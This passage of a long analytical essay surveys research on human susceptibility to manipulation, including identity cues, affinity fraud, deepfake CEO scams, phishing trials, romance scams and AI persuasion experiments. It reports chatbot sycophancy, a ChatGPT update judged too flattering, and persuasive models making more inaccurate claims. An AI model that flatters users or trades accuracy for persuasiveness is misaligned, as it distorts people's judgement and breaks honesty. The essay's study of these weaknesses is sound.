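This gives the party leader real control over opinions, but an outsider would have to persuade the leader to speak, or fake an endorsement and hope that nobody soon denied it. Jakob's forged press release worked in much the same way and lasted less than a day.

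There may also be a way to exploit identity without a leader. In *Us vs Them*, Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (2026) surveyed 12,960 Americans on ten political issues. Before giving their opinions, some participants picked the group that most threatened "people like them" from one of two lists. The economic list included tax-evading billionaires and trade union activists, and the cultural list included evangelicals and supporters of Black Lives Matter. These participants then described their own side and the other side. A control group instead answered questions about which animals they found threatening.

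Thinking about an enemy increased the disagreement between conservatives and progressives by 8 to 35 percent, depending on the issue, even though nobody received any news or arguments. The researchers measured opinions in the same survey, so it isn't clear how long the effect lasts. It is also hard to target, which matters to a politician seeking votes but not to someone who only wants people to quarrel. The researchers point out that a right-wing politician who stirs up a cultural conflict may win over religious voters who favour welfare spending, but drive away libertarians.

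### Moral reframing

People usually argue from their own values. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer asked liberals to write arguments for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and only 9 percent appealed to values that conservatives tend to stress, such as loyalty. In further experiments published in 2015, the two researchers wrote such arguments themselves. One described gay couples as proud and patriotic Americans. Another appealed to purity, saying that universal health care would mean fewer infected and diseased people. Both persuaded conservatives more than the usual arguments about fairness did. Liberals likewise supported military spending more after reading that the armed forces help poor people get ahead.

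This technique, called moral reframing, works for candidates too. Jan Voelkel, Joseph Mernyk and Willer found that an imaginary candidate with left-wing economic policies gained support by talking about patriotism, family and tradition. Researchers have since had chatbots write reframed arguments.

Whether this exploits anyone depends on the argument. If health care would reduce disease, telling a conservative so gives them a reason they can check, even if it isn't the writer's own reason. The experiments measured support on a survey, usually moments after people had read a single text. In a real campaign, opponents would also know how to talk about patriotism.

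### Affinity fraud

In affinity fraud, a swindler belongs to the victims' religious, ethnic or professional group, or pretends to, and often gets respected members who don't know the scheme is a scam to vouch for it. The roofer in the earlier example would be more likely to fool the widow if he joined her church.

Ephren Taylor, a minister's son, toured American churches, including a megachurch near Atlanta, giving talks about investing in a way that helped the community. He took more than $16 million from over 400 people, and in 2015 a judge sentenced him to more than 19 years in prison. Bernard Madoff's fraud spread partly through Jewish charities and social circles, and its investors lost over $17 billion that they had paid in.

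Trusting someone from the same congregation is usually sensible, because members know one another's reputations and a cheat has a lot to lose. A swindler exploits that trust, and the group's loyalty helps to hide the fraud, because members often try to settle the matter among themselves instead of going to the police. The damage can also spread to honest people. Umit Gurun, Noah Stoffman and Scott Yonker found that after Madoff's arrest, people in the communities hit by his fraud withdrew money from investment advisers who had nothing to do with him.

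It is hard to say how often affinity fraud works, because most known cases come from prosecutions, which leave out swindlers who convinced nobody and those who were never caught.

### Identity fusion

Some people feel so strongly joined to a group that an attack on it feels like an attack on themselves. The psychologist William Swann and colleagues call this identity fusion. They measure it by asking people to choose among pictures of two circles, a small one for the person and a large one for the group. People who choose the picture with the small circle entirely inside the large one count as fused.

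In surveys in Spain, fused people were far more likely than others to say they would jump in front of a runaway trolley to save fellow Spaniards. That dilemma was hypothetical, but Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues found fusion in a real war when they surveyed 179 Libyan revolutionaries in 2011. Nearly all were fused with their battalions, and many of the frontline fighters felt closer to their battalion than to their own families.

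An outsider can make use of fusion once it exists. In one set of experiments by Swann's team, exercise that raised volunteers' heart rates made fused people more willing to act for their group but had no such effect on the rest. Creating fusion is probably harder. It seems to grow out of intense shared experiences such as war, though the fighters may have been unusually devoted before they joined. An army or a sect that has months with its recruits might be able to create it, but a stranger using advertising probably could not.

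### Clown attacks

The clown attack that trevor described, in which an idea gets ridiculous advocates, is a party endorsement in reverse. It could make the audience agree with the idea less or avoid thinking about it at all.

There is decent evidence that unpopular advocates reduce support for an idea somewhat. Stephen Nicholson found in 2012 that Americans turned against a policy when the other party's leader endorsed it. Ifat Maoz and colleagues found that Israeli Jews liked a peace proposal written by Israel's own government less when they were told that Palestinians had written it. In a study by Nadia Bashir and colleagues, people were less willing to change their habits for the environment after reading an appeal from a stereotypical, rally-organising activist than after reading the same appeal from a milder one.

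Extreme advocates can also help their own side. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg reported that when one faction of a protest movement used radical tactics, people gave more support to the moderate faction, which looked reasonable by comparison. An attacker who hired ridiculous advocates to discredit a movement might therefore improve the standing of its other members.

The more alarming part of trevor's claim is that people avoid thinking about an idea because of who holds it, but no published experiment seems to have tested this. In a simple test, researchers could offer people the same article under a respected or a ridiculous name and record who opens it, reads it and mentions it to a friend.

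The theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory became associated with Trump and his allies, its most visible supporters in 2020, and many scientists and journalists dismissed it that year. There is no good evidence that anyone created this association deliberately, and the stigma faded. President Biden ordered an intelligence review of the question in May 2021, and by 2023 polls found that most Americans thought the theory was probably true.

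### What identity gives an attacker

| | Arguing against the belief | Party cues | Affinity fraud | Clown attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often does it work? | Usually, but only a little | Reliably on average, more on some issues than others | Unknown, since most known cases come from prosecutions | Unknown |
| Can the attacker choose the outcome? | Only the direction | Yes, if they can speak for the party or fake it | Yes, the money goes where they say | They can only put people off |
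| How many people does it work on? | Most, by similar amounts | Mostly strong partisans and people who know little about the issue | Hundreds or thousands in one network | Unknown |
| Does the target notice? | Yes | They notice the endorsement but deny that it matters | Usually not until the money stops | Perhaps not |
| How long does it last? | Varies, and few studies check | Few studies check, but a leader can repeat it | Savings may never come back | Perhaps until someone respectable takes up the idea |
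| How hard is it to repair? | Being open to argument needs no repair | Hard, though good arguments still count | Easier, by checking the seller independently | Probably easy, by finding better advocates |

Affinity fraud does the most harm per victim and requires no special knowledge of psychology. Party cues reach far more people, but few people can give them convincingly, and most of those are well-known politicians whose followers chose to listen to them.

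### Would fewer identities help?

Graham's advice is the nearest thing to a patch, but nobody seems to have tested it. A proper trial would have to randomly assign some people to give up parts of their identity, and few people would agree to take part.

The closest research is on self-affirmation, in which people write about something they value, such as their family, before they read anything threatening. The idea, similar to the forum argument about the preacher, is that people should defend a belief less when reminded that their worth doesn't depend on it. Some early experiments were encouraging, but in 2022 Benjamin Lyons and colleagues brought together studies by several teams on factual beliefs, conspiracy theories and hostility between parties, and the exercise had little effect on any of them.

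Dropping a political label may not do much to reduce polarisation. In the experiment by Gennaioli and colleagues, thinking about an enemy increased disagreement even among people who called themselves independents. But people who thought about two groups they didn't expect to disagree much were less polarised than similar people in the control group. Which identity someone is thinking about may matter more than how many they have.

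The advice also has drawbacks. Tegan Cruwys and colleagues followed more than 4,000 older people in England, some of whom were depressed and belonged to no groups. Those who then joined one group were 24 percent less likely to be depressed years later, and those who joined three were 63 percent less likely. People who are already recovering probably find it easier to join groups, so joining may not explain the whole difference. Graham was warning against labels rather than groups, and someone can sing in a church choir without defending everything the church teaches. But it is hard to spend years among people who share a label without coming to care about it.

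A narrower defence is much less demanding. Before the widow invests with a man from her congregation, she can look him up in the regulator's records and ask an accountant from outside the church to read the contract.

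## Trust, authority and attachment

Affinity fraud exploits the trust between members of a group, not a flaw in anyone's reasoning. Most real attacks on people exploit social rules in the same way. For example, an attacker may pose as the finance director, because staff pay what the director tells them to pay, or as a bank, because customers answer when their bank calls about a problem.

Social rules are more useful to an attacker than biases are, partly because an attacker can use them to prompt a specific action. An anchor only moves an estimate partway towards a number, whereas an instruction from the finance director specifies the amount, the account and the deadline. A victim can reason correctly and still follow that instruction if they are wrong about who is asking.

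### The Arup fraud

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in Arup's Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. He was suspicious at first but, according to Dezeen, felt reassured when he joined a video call and saw people who looked and sounded like colleagues he recognised. Police said the fraudsters had faked these colleagues using public YouTube videos of them (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

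Over a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, according to the South China Morning Post. They totalled HK$200 million, or $25.6 million (Fortune, 2024). He discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters.

The fake video overcame the employee's doubts, but the fraud also depended on ordinary office practices. Finance staff are supposed to follow the chief financial officer's instructions, and because companies keep some deals secret, the employee had a reason not to ask around.

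Similar frauds don't always need a video call. A chief executive sent $36.3 million for a fake acquisition after scammers posed as the chairman on WhatsApp (IBTimes UK, *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO*, 2026). *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes $108 million in transfers from the bank Fideuram, of which about €36 million is still missing. American prosecutors have charged three men with using deepfakes of executives and lawyers to get more than $129 million from businesses (Markovic, *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses*, 2026).

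Nobody knows how often such attempts fail, since companies have little reason to announce them. One failed attempt, at Ferrari, became public in 2024. An executive there grew suspicious of a caller who sounded like the chief executive and asked which book he had just recommended, and the caller hung up.

### Principles of influence

The psychologist Robert Cialdini spent several years training alongside salespeople, fundraisers and advertisers to learn how they got people to agree. In *Influence* (1984), he reduced their methods to six principles. People return favours, stick to what they have already said or done, copy what others are doing, say yes to people they like, defer to authority, and want things more when they seem scarce. He later added a seventh, unity, which is the pull of a shared identity.

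Stajano and Wilson (2011), in *Understanding Scam Victims*, reached a similar list by studying fraud. Frank Stajano is a security researcher, and Paul Wilson co-presented *The Real Hustle*, a BBC series that secretly filmed hundreds of scams on unsuspecting people and returned their money. Two of their seven principles match Cialdini's principles of authority and copying others. Their time principle, that people reason less when deciding under time pressure, is close to scarcity. Their kindness principle is loosely related to returning favours, but a fraudster can exploit kindness without first doing the victim a favour.

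The other three are distraction, "need and greed", and dishonesty. Someone desperate for a job may be too absorbed in the application to ask whether the recruitment agency exists. The victim's own dishonesty helps the fraudster afterwards, because a victim who thought the deal was slightly illegal is afraid to call the police.

Stajano and Wilson argue that people fall for scams "not because they are gullible but because they are human". Their evidence can't show how often this happens, because it comes from a television programme, which has little reason to show people who walk away. They also say that the programme was not a controlled experiment. Both lists are better at explaining why a fraud worked than at predicting whether the next one will.

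### What it would cost to stop trusting people

Most of these habits are worth keeping. A patient who takes a doctor's advice usually does better than one who works out the treatment alone. Colleagues who return favours get more done, and most urgent messages from a child's school really are urgent.

The economists Jeffrey Butler, Paola Giuliano and Luigi Guiso compared Europeans' incomes with how far they thought most people could be trusted, and found that moderately trusting people earned the most. Very trusting people earned less, probably because others cheated them more often. Very distrustful people also earned less, probably because they passed up good opportunities. At either extreme, the loss was comparable to the income people lose by not going to college.

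The comparison shows only a correlation, and poverty may make people distrustful. But if it is even roughly right, losing trust would cost more than most scams do. In a 2017 review, David Burnes and colleagues estimated that about 1 in 18 older Americans experiences financial fraud in a year, whereas a distrustful person would bear the cost of distrust every year.

### Milgram's experiments

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s are the most famous evidence that people obey authority too readily. An experimenter asked volunteers to give another man, the "learner", a stronger electric shock each time he made a mistake. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the first published version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

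People often quote that 65 percent as if it measured human obedience in general. It changed a great deal with the circumstances:

| Version | Volunteers | Gave the highest shock |
|---|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, pounding on the wall | 40 | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 40 | 40% |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | 40 | About 21% |
| An apparent fellow volunteer gives the orders | 20 | 20% |
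| Two fellow "teachers" refuse to go on | 40 | 10% |
| Two experimenters disagree about going on | 20 | 0% |

Nick Haslam, Steve Loughnan and Gina Perry combined the results of 21 versions of Milgram's obedience experiment in 2014 and found that 43.6 percent of 740 people obeyed to the end. Jerry Burger repeated the experiment in 2009 but, for ethical reasons, stopped at 150 volts, the point where the learner first demands to be let out. Of his 40 volunteers, 28 were ready to continue, compared with 33 of 40 in Milgram's version.

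It is less clear that they were obeying orders. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz studied recorded interviews with 46 of Milgram's obedient volunteers, and 33 of them said they had thought the learner wasn't really coming to harm. Perry and colleagues found that volunteers who believed in the shocks were more likely to stop. Like the volunteers who threw acid in the hypnosis experiment, many people therefore seem to have trusted the experimenter not to let anyone get hurt. When Burger's experimenter told people they had no choice, the closest he came to a direct order, nobody continued.

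Two experiments on nurses are closer to the Arup case. In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues had a stranger claiming to be a doctor telephone 22 nurses and tell them to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one set out to give it before an observer stopped them. Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give the overdose. These nurses also respected doctors, but they knew enough about the drug to be suspicious and could ask a colleague.

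### How many people fall for phishing?

Phishing uses deceptive messages, usually emails, to get people to click a link, open a file or type in a password. It is easier to study than most fraud because employers send harmless imitations to their staff and count the clicks.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent trial of phishing training with a proper comparison group. It followed 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, who each received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. Only 1.8 percent clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 30.8 percent clicked on one about holiday policy. About 10 percent of staff clicked in the first month, and by the eighth month 56 percent had clicked at least once.

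AI has made it cheap to personalise phishing emails. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 people at a German university. The click rate was 3.9 percent for generic emails, 10.0 percent for emails personalised by AI and 24.2 percent for emails personalised by hand. The AI versions cost about 3 cents each, or roughly 30 cents per click. The true danger may be greater, because the models were fairly simple and, according to BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, the participants had received security training and knew they were in a study.

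*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher rates among 101 participants. Emails written entirely by AI and those written by human experts each got clicks from 54 percent of recipients, compared with 12 percent for ordinary phishing emails. Yet when Fred Heiding and Reuters sent nine AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, only about 11 percent clicked (Carrier Management, 2025). The three groups differed in who took part and what the emails offered, so no single figure shows how persuasive AI-written phishing is.

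People who click on a phishing email do not always go on to give up their password. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 rounds of simulated phishing sent to 19,341 staff at an American university. Staff clicked on 12.5 percent of the emails, but in the rounds that asked for a password, only 3.0 percent gave one.

### Who loses the money?

Losses are far more concentrated than clicks. In 2024 the FBI's complaint centre received 193,407 complaints about phishing and similar impersonation, with total losses of $70 million, or about $360 each. It received only 21,442 complaints about business email compromise, in which fraudsters impersonate an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. Those losses came to $2.77 billion, about $129,000 each. (Phishing often comes first in a larger fraud that the FBI counts elsewhere, and many victims never complain.)

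Age affects how much people lose to fraud more clearly than whether they lose anything. The McKnight Brain Institute calls older age a major risk factor for falling for phishing (*Older age shown as major risk factor in falling for phishing scams*). But in the US Federal Trade Commission's figures for 2023, 44 percent of people in their twenties who reported a fraud had lost money, compared with 25 percent of people in their seventies. The median loss was $803 for the older group and $480 for the younger.

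Loneliness can also make people easier to exploit, and some criminals look for it. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance scams, many of them victims of trafficking. In these scams, a scammer spends weeks or months becoming a target's friend or partner before suggesting a fraudulent investment. Because this takes so much work, the gangs screen people early for money and loneliness, and drop those who reply rarely or keep expressing doubts.

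Peter Lichtenberg and colleagues used a survey of 4,440 older Americans to test whether depression and social dissatisfaction are linked to being defrauded. Among those who were both the most depressed and the least satisfied with their social lives, 14 percent reported a fraud within five years, compared with 4 percent of everyone else.

When a person is targeted may matter as much as their temperament. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), new employees made up less than 10 percent of a workforce but about 25 percent of those who fell for simulated phishing while the new employees were settling in. They were roughly three times as likely to be fooled as other staff, presumably because they didn't yet know what a normal request looked like. Hydari and colleagues cite research showing that multitasking and heavy demands on memory make people much worse at spotting phishing.

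Even a person's own record only weakly predicts whether they will click. In Hydari and colleagues' data, people who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0 percent of the time, compared with 9.3 percent for people who hadn't. At those rates, about three-quarters of the clicks in each round come from people who hadn't clicked on the previous email, so an employer who gave extra protection only to known clickers would miss most of the clicks.

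### Does training help?

Ho and colleagues randomly assigned the hospital's staff to four kinds of training or to none. Staff in the training groups who clicked on an imitation phishing email saw a page explaining their mistake, while the others saw an error message. On average, the training groups' click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. How recently people had completed the hospital's compulsory annual course made no significant difference.

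An attacker usually needs only one person to click. If each of $n$ employees clicks independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With 50 employees and a click rate of 10 percent, the chance that at least one employee clicks is 99.5 percent. Cutting the click rate to 8.3 percent reduces that chance to 98.7 percent.

The result was poor partly because people ignored the lesson. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and staff completed only 24 percent of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to click later, though they may have been more careful people to begin with.

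Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, reached a similar conclusion in a study of 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, by contrast, reports that susceptibility fell by 52 percent within six to eight months. But click rates vary so much between emails that, as Ho and colleagues argue, a fall over time means little unless untrained people receive the same emails.

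A shorter lesson has done better in a test. Aydin (2025), in *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence*, describes a randomised trial of "Think First, Verify Always", a three-minute lesson on reasoning independently and checking important information. Among 151 participants, those who took the lesson scored 65.3 percent on a set of security scenarios, compared with 57.4 percent for the rest. But people taking such a test know that something may be wrong, and the hospital's staff did not know this when they opened an email about their holidays.

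### Calling back on a known number

A procedure can protect people who have already been deceived. If company rules require staff to confirm any large or unusual payment by calling a number from the company's own directory, a fraudster who controls the email and the video call still doesn't control the confirmation call. At Arup, contact with headquarters exposed the fraud, but only after the employee had sent the money.

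A rule that staff confirm payment requests by phone has to be selective. If a finance office handles 10,000 requests a year and each call takes five minutes, confirming all of them would take more than 800 hours. Confirming only the 100 that involve a new account or a very large sum would take about eight hours, and staff could keep trusting their colleagues on the rest.

The rule also has to apply to requests from the boss. Stajano and Wilson argue that an organisation must let staff challenge authority if it expects them to check, and should not blame them for obeying a fraudster if it expects unquestioning obedience. An employee who fears annoying the chief financial officer won't call to check, even if the manual requires it.

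There seems to be no large trial of calling back comparable to the hospital's trial of training, but a related defence, the physical security key, has had at least one good test. In 2022 someone sent at least 76 employees of the internet company Cloudflare text messages that led to a fake login page. Three entered their passwords, but the attacker still couldn't get in because Cloudflare's staff also need a key that works only with the genuine site.

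### Attachment to chatbots

ELIZA, a simple program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, turned users' statements back into questions. It was far less engaging to talk to than modern chatbots, but users confided in it so readily that Weizenbaum's own secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

In January 2023 an engineer writing as blaked published *How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI* on LessWrong. Over several days of conversation, blaked had gone from looking down on language models to falling in love with a character played by one, and began to worry about the ethics of keeping it confined. Knowing how the system worked gave blaked little protection.

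Alice Blair's later forum post, *Cautions about LLMs in Human Cognitive Loops*, applies the warning to people who use AI as an extension of their own thinking. Blair asked a model for deceptive arguments about machine learning. It failed to fool Blair in familiar areas, but in one unfamiliar area Blair couldn't find the flaw even after a hint. The post suggests being more suspicious when AI advises something hard to reverse, such as buying a house, than when it advises going for a walk. One commenter preferred never to talk to language models.

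These accounts come from people who had something striking to report, but Gressel and colleagues ran an experiment. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI. Both partners tried to build trust, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The volunteers trusted the AI more, and 46 percent complied with its request, compared with 18 percent for the human's.

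With so few volunteers, that is a difference of about six people. The two partners also recommended different apps. The humans were university staff with six hours of training, so a professional scammer might have done better. Even so, the result suggests that an attacker could use a chatbot to do the slow work of building trust. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said their gangs already used ChatGPT daily, mostly for translating and polishing messages. They said full automation was still more expensive than trafficked workers.

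### Flattery

Chatbots can also influence people without an attacker. Companies train them partly on what users like, and users like agreement, so the chatbots learn to agree with them. Researchers call this sycophancy. On Michael Klenk's account of manipulation, it could count as manipulative even if nobody at the company wanted to mislead anyone.

Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel they had had, flattering answers made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Participants also trusted the flattering models more and were more willing to use them again.

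In 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues found something similar for politics in three experiments with 3,285 people. Talking to an agreeable chatbot left people with more extreme and more confident opinions. People considered the agreeable chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one biased, which would make the flattery hard to notice.

Both teams measured the effects of short conversations, whereas Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who chose to use it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people used it more. The effects of using voice or text, and of having personal or non-personal conversations, were less consistent.

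Serious harm appears to be much rarer than flattery. In 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude and judged that roughly 1 in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a conspiracy theory. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't show how many of them would have been ill anyway.

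Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did so in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. More than a dozen private lawsuits also allege harm. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policy.

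### How severe are these weaknesses?

| | Phishing emails | Fake executives | Romance scams | Flattering chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often does it work? | From 2 to 31 percent clicked, depending on the email | Unknown, since failures rarely become public | Unknown, since most evidence comes from victims and insiders | Fairly reliably in experiments, on confidence and opinions |
| Can the attacker choose the outcome? | Yes, but usually only a click or a password | Yes, down to the amount and the account | Yes, once the victim trusts them | Usually there is no attacker, and users mostly hear their own views back |
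| How many people does it work on? | Most, given enough attempts | Few, since the target must control large payments | Few, after a lot of screening | Many slightly, and very few severely |
| Does the target notice? | Often not | Sometimes, but reassurance can overcome their doubts | Often not until they try to withdraw money | Often not, since agreement seems unbiased |
| How long does it last? | Until someone changes the password, or longer if data is stolen | Permanently, for money that nobody recovers | Savings may never come back, and the distress can last | Few studies check beyond a few weeks |
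| How hard is it to repair? | Hard with training, easier with physical login keys | Fairly easy, by calling a known number | Hard, since checking feels like a betrayal | Easier in the chatbot than in the user |

Impersonating an executive gives an attacker the most control for the least effort, but it is also among the easiest scams to stop, because a company can require employees to call someone before sending money. Romance scams are harder to stop because a lonely person has no such rule to follow. Some banks therefore delay unusual payments, which at least gives a relative time to ask questions.

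Flattery is the only one of the four that an engineer can fix for everyone at once. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that users complained, and the company began restoring the earlier version within days.

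## How far people can be argued into things

A flattering chatbot mostly repeats people's own views back to them. Someone who wants to change those views has to offer reasons, real or apparent, which the listener can reject. Some psychologists think people are rather good at rejecting bad reasons, and the poor results of most election campaigns seem to support this view. But in recent experiments, chatbots that argued with tens of thousands of people changed their opinions far more than campaigns usually do.

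### Epistemic vigilance

In 1990 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues taught volunteers supposed Hopi words, using sentences such as "A Monishna is a star". After each sentence, a signal showed whether it was true or false. People who were distracted during the signal later tended to remember false sentences as true. Gilbert concluded that people automatically believe what they hear and need some effort to reject it afterwards. If so, an attacker could make people believe a false claim just by keeping them too distracted to reject it.

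Sperber, Clément and colleagues, in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), doubt that belief is automatic. They argue that nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so the volunteers had no reason to make the effort. When Uri Hasson and colleagues used sentences whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", people no longer believed them automatically.

Sperber and colleagues use "epistemic vigilance" for the checks people apply to what others tell them. They compare it to walking through a crowd, where people trust one another not to collide, but only because everyone is watching where the others are going, usually without being aware of it.

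People use some of these checks to judge whether a source is both well informed and honest. Three-year-olds already prefer to learn from people who have been right before. Adults judge whether a stranger looks trustworthy within a tenth of a second, though it isn't clear how accurate those judgements are. People are bad at detecting lies from someone's manner, including lies told by three-year-olds.

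People also check the content of what they are told. Understanding a sentence brings related beliefs to mind, so they can notice a contradiction with little extra effort. If a woman thinks her neighbour is a doctor and a friend tells her the neighbour is 22, she will realise that either she or her friend must be wrong, because nobody qualifies that young.

A speaker who meets this kind of resistance can offer an argument, which lets the listener check that the claim fits with other things they believe. Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier think human reasoning evolved mainly for making and checking such arguments. That would make confirmation bias, which Melton wanted to score as a vulnerability, a normal part of arguing, since someone trying to convince others needs reasons for their own side. The bias does little harm when people who disagree check one another's arguments, but it can make a group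 that already agrees more extreme.

### Would gullible listeners have stopped listening?

The case for vigilance rests partly on evolution. Suppose a listener gains $b$ from believing a true message and loses $c$ from believing a false one. If a share $p$ of messages are false and the listener catches a share $v$ of those, the average message is worth

$$(1-p)\,b - p\,(1-v)\,c$$

If a false message does four times as much harm as a true one does good, someone who believes everything benefits from listening only when fewer than a fifth of messages are false, while someone who catches three-quarters of the falsehoods benefits as long as fewer than half are false. If our ancestors had been easy to mislead, speakers would have exploited them until listening did more harm than good, and people would have stopped listening. People still listen, so Sperber and colleagues infer that vigilance evolved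 alongside communication.

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier applies this argument to mass persuasion. He thinks propagandists, advertisers and preachers succeed mainly when they tell people what they are already inclined to accept. Nazi propaganda, for instance, seems to have worked best in parts of Germany with a history of antisemitism. Attempts to "brainwash" American prisoners during the Korean War had little success, and only 21 of the thousands captured chose to stay with their captors.

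One objection is that listening only has to benefit people on average. Reed warblers do well by feeding whatever chick is in their nest, even though cuckoos have long exploited this. Human vigilance could likewise be good enough to keep people listening and still leave many weaknesses for fraudsters to exploit.

Surroundings can also change faster than people evolve. Vigilance developed among people who mostly knew one another and could shun a liar. The Arup employee had good reason to trust familiar faces and voices, because until recently nobody could fake them on a video call.

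People are also under little evolutionary pressure to reject falsehoods that do them no harm, since $c$ is then close to zero. Mercier accepts this, and thinks it explains why people can hold wild beliefs without acting on them. In 2016 a rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding a child abuse ring. Most believers did nothing or left hostile reviews, which is a strange response to such a crime. But one man went there and fired a rifle. Beliefs that don't harm the believer can also harm everyone else, as in Kahan's account of politics.

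Vigilance can also fail where the stakes are high. In Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness*, the anthropologist Pascal Boyer describes a movement whose members shut out dissenters and seem to have given up their usual caution. Excluding dissenters removes the people who would have caught the group's mistakes.

### Campaigns before a general election

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns with nine of their own. Most tested the effect of contacting randomly chosen voters by methods such as canvassing, phone calls and mail. In the last two months before a general election, contact changed support for a candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). That is about one vote for every 800 people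 contacted, and the true effect could well be zero.

Kalla and Broockman think this is because voters have by then heard most of what they care to know, and decide by party loyalty. Rival campaigns cancelling each other out can't explain it, since the experiments compared contacted and uncontacted voters in the same race. Contact had a larger effect, about 3.2 points, on ballot measures, where the options have no party label. It also seemed to work in general elections when it came months early and researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect had gone by election day.

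Campaigns can sometimes do better by searching for persuadable people. Before the 2016 election, the canvassing organisation Working America ran early experiments to see which groups of voters responded, then concentrated on them. In a briefing on the research, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than the usual targeting. Working America found a weakness by trial and measurement, as trevor predicted, but the method takes a large organisation and works only in some elections.

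### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on arguing with AI. The experiments involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, participants ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than people who had no such conversation.

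The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions at random. The basic one was to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect 2.29 points larger than the basic instruction's. Moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, did worse than the basic instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which a persuader asks about people's experiences and listens sympathetically.

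Personalisation added only 0.43 points, even though some versions used the person's age, politics and own explanation of their view. This fits the doubts about personality-matched adverts. Conversation mattered much more. Talking with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from the same model.

The team also trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. It helped the large commercial models much less, by about 0.6 points. Training a model with ten times as much computing power would add an estimated 1.6 points.

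Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also increased the number of checkable claims they made. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate, but the more persuasive models and instructions tended to produce more errors. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

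Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. About 29.7 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors may be a side effect of the persuasion rather than a cause, because telling one model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying persuades people.

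For GPT-4o, most of the effect had faded a month later, but 36 to 42 percent remained, which is a large share for a single conversation.

Opinions on issues may be easier to change than votes. Before the 2024 American presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had a chatbot argue for Kamala Harris, which moved Trump supporters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations before elections in Canada and Poland moved opponents by about 10. These effects are much larger than the campaign average, but the studies measured what people said after a conversation they had agreed to have, rather than how they voted.

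### Newer models against expert humans

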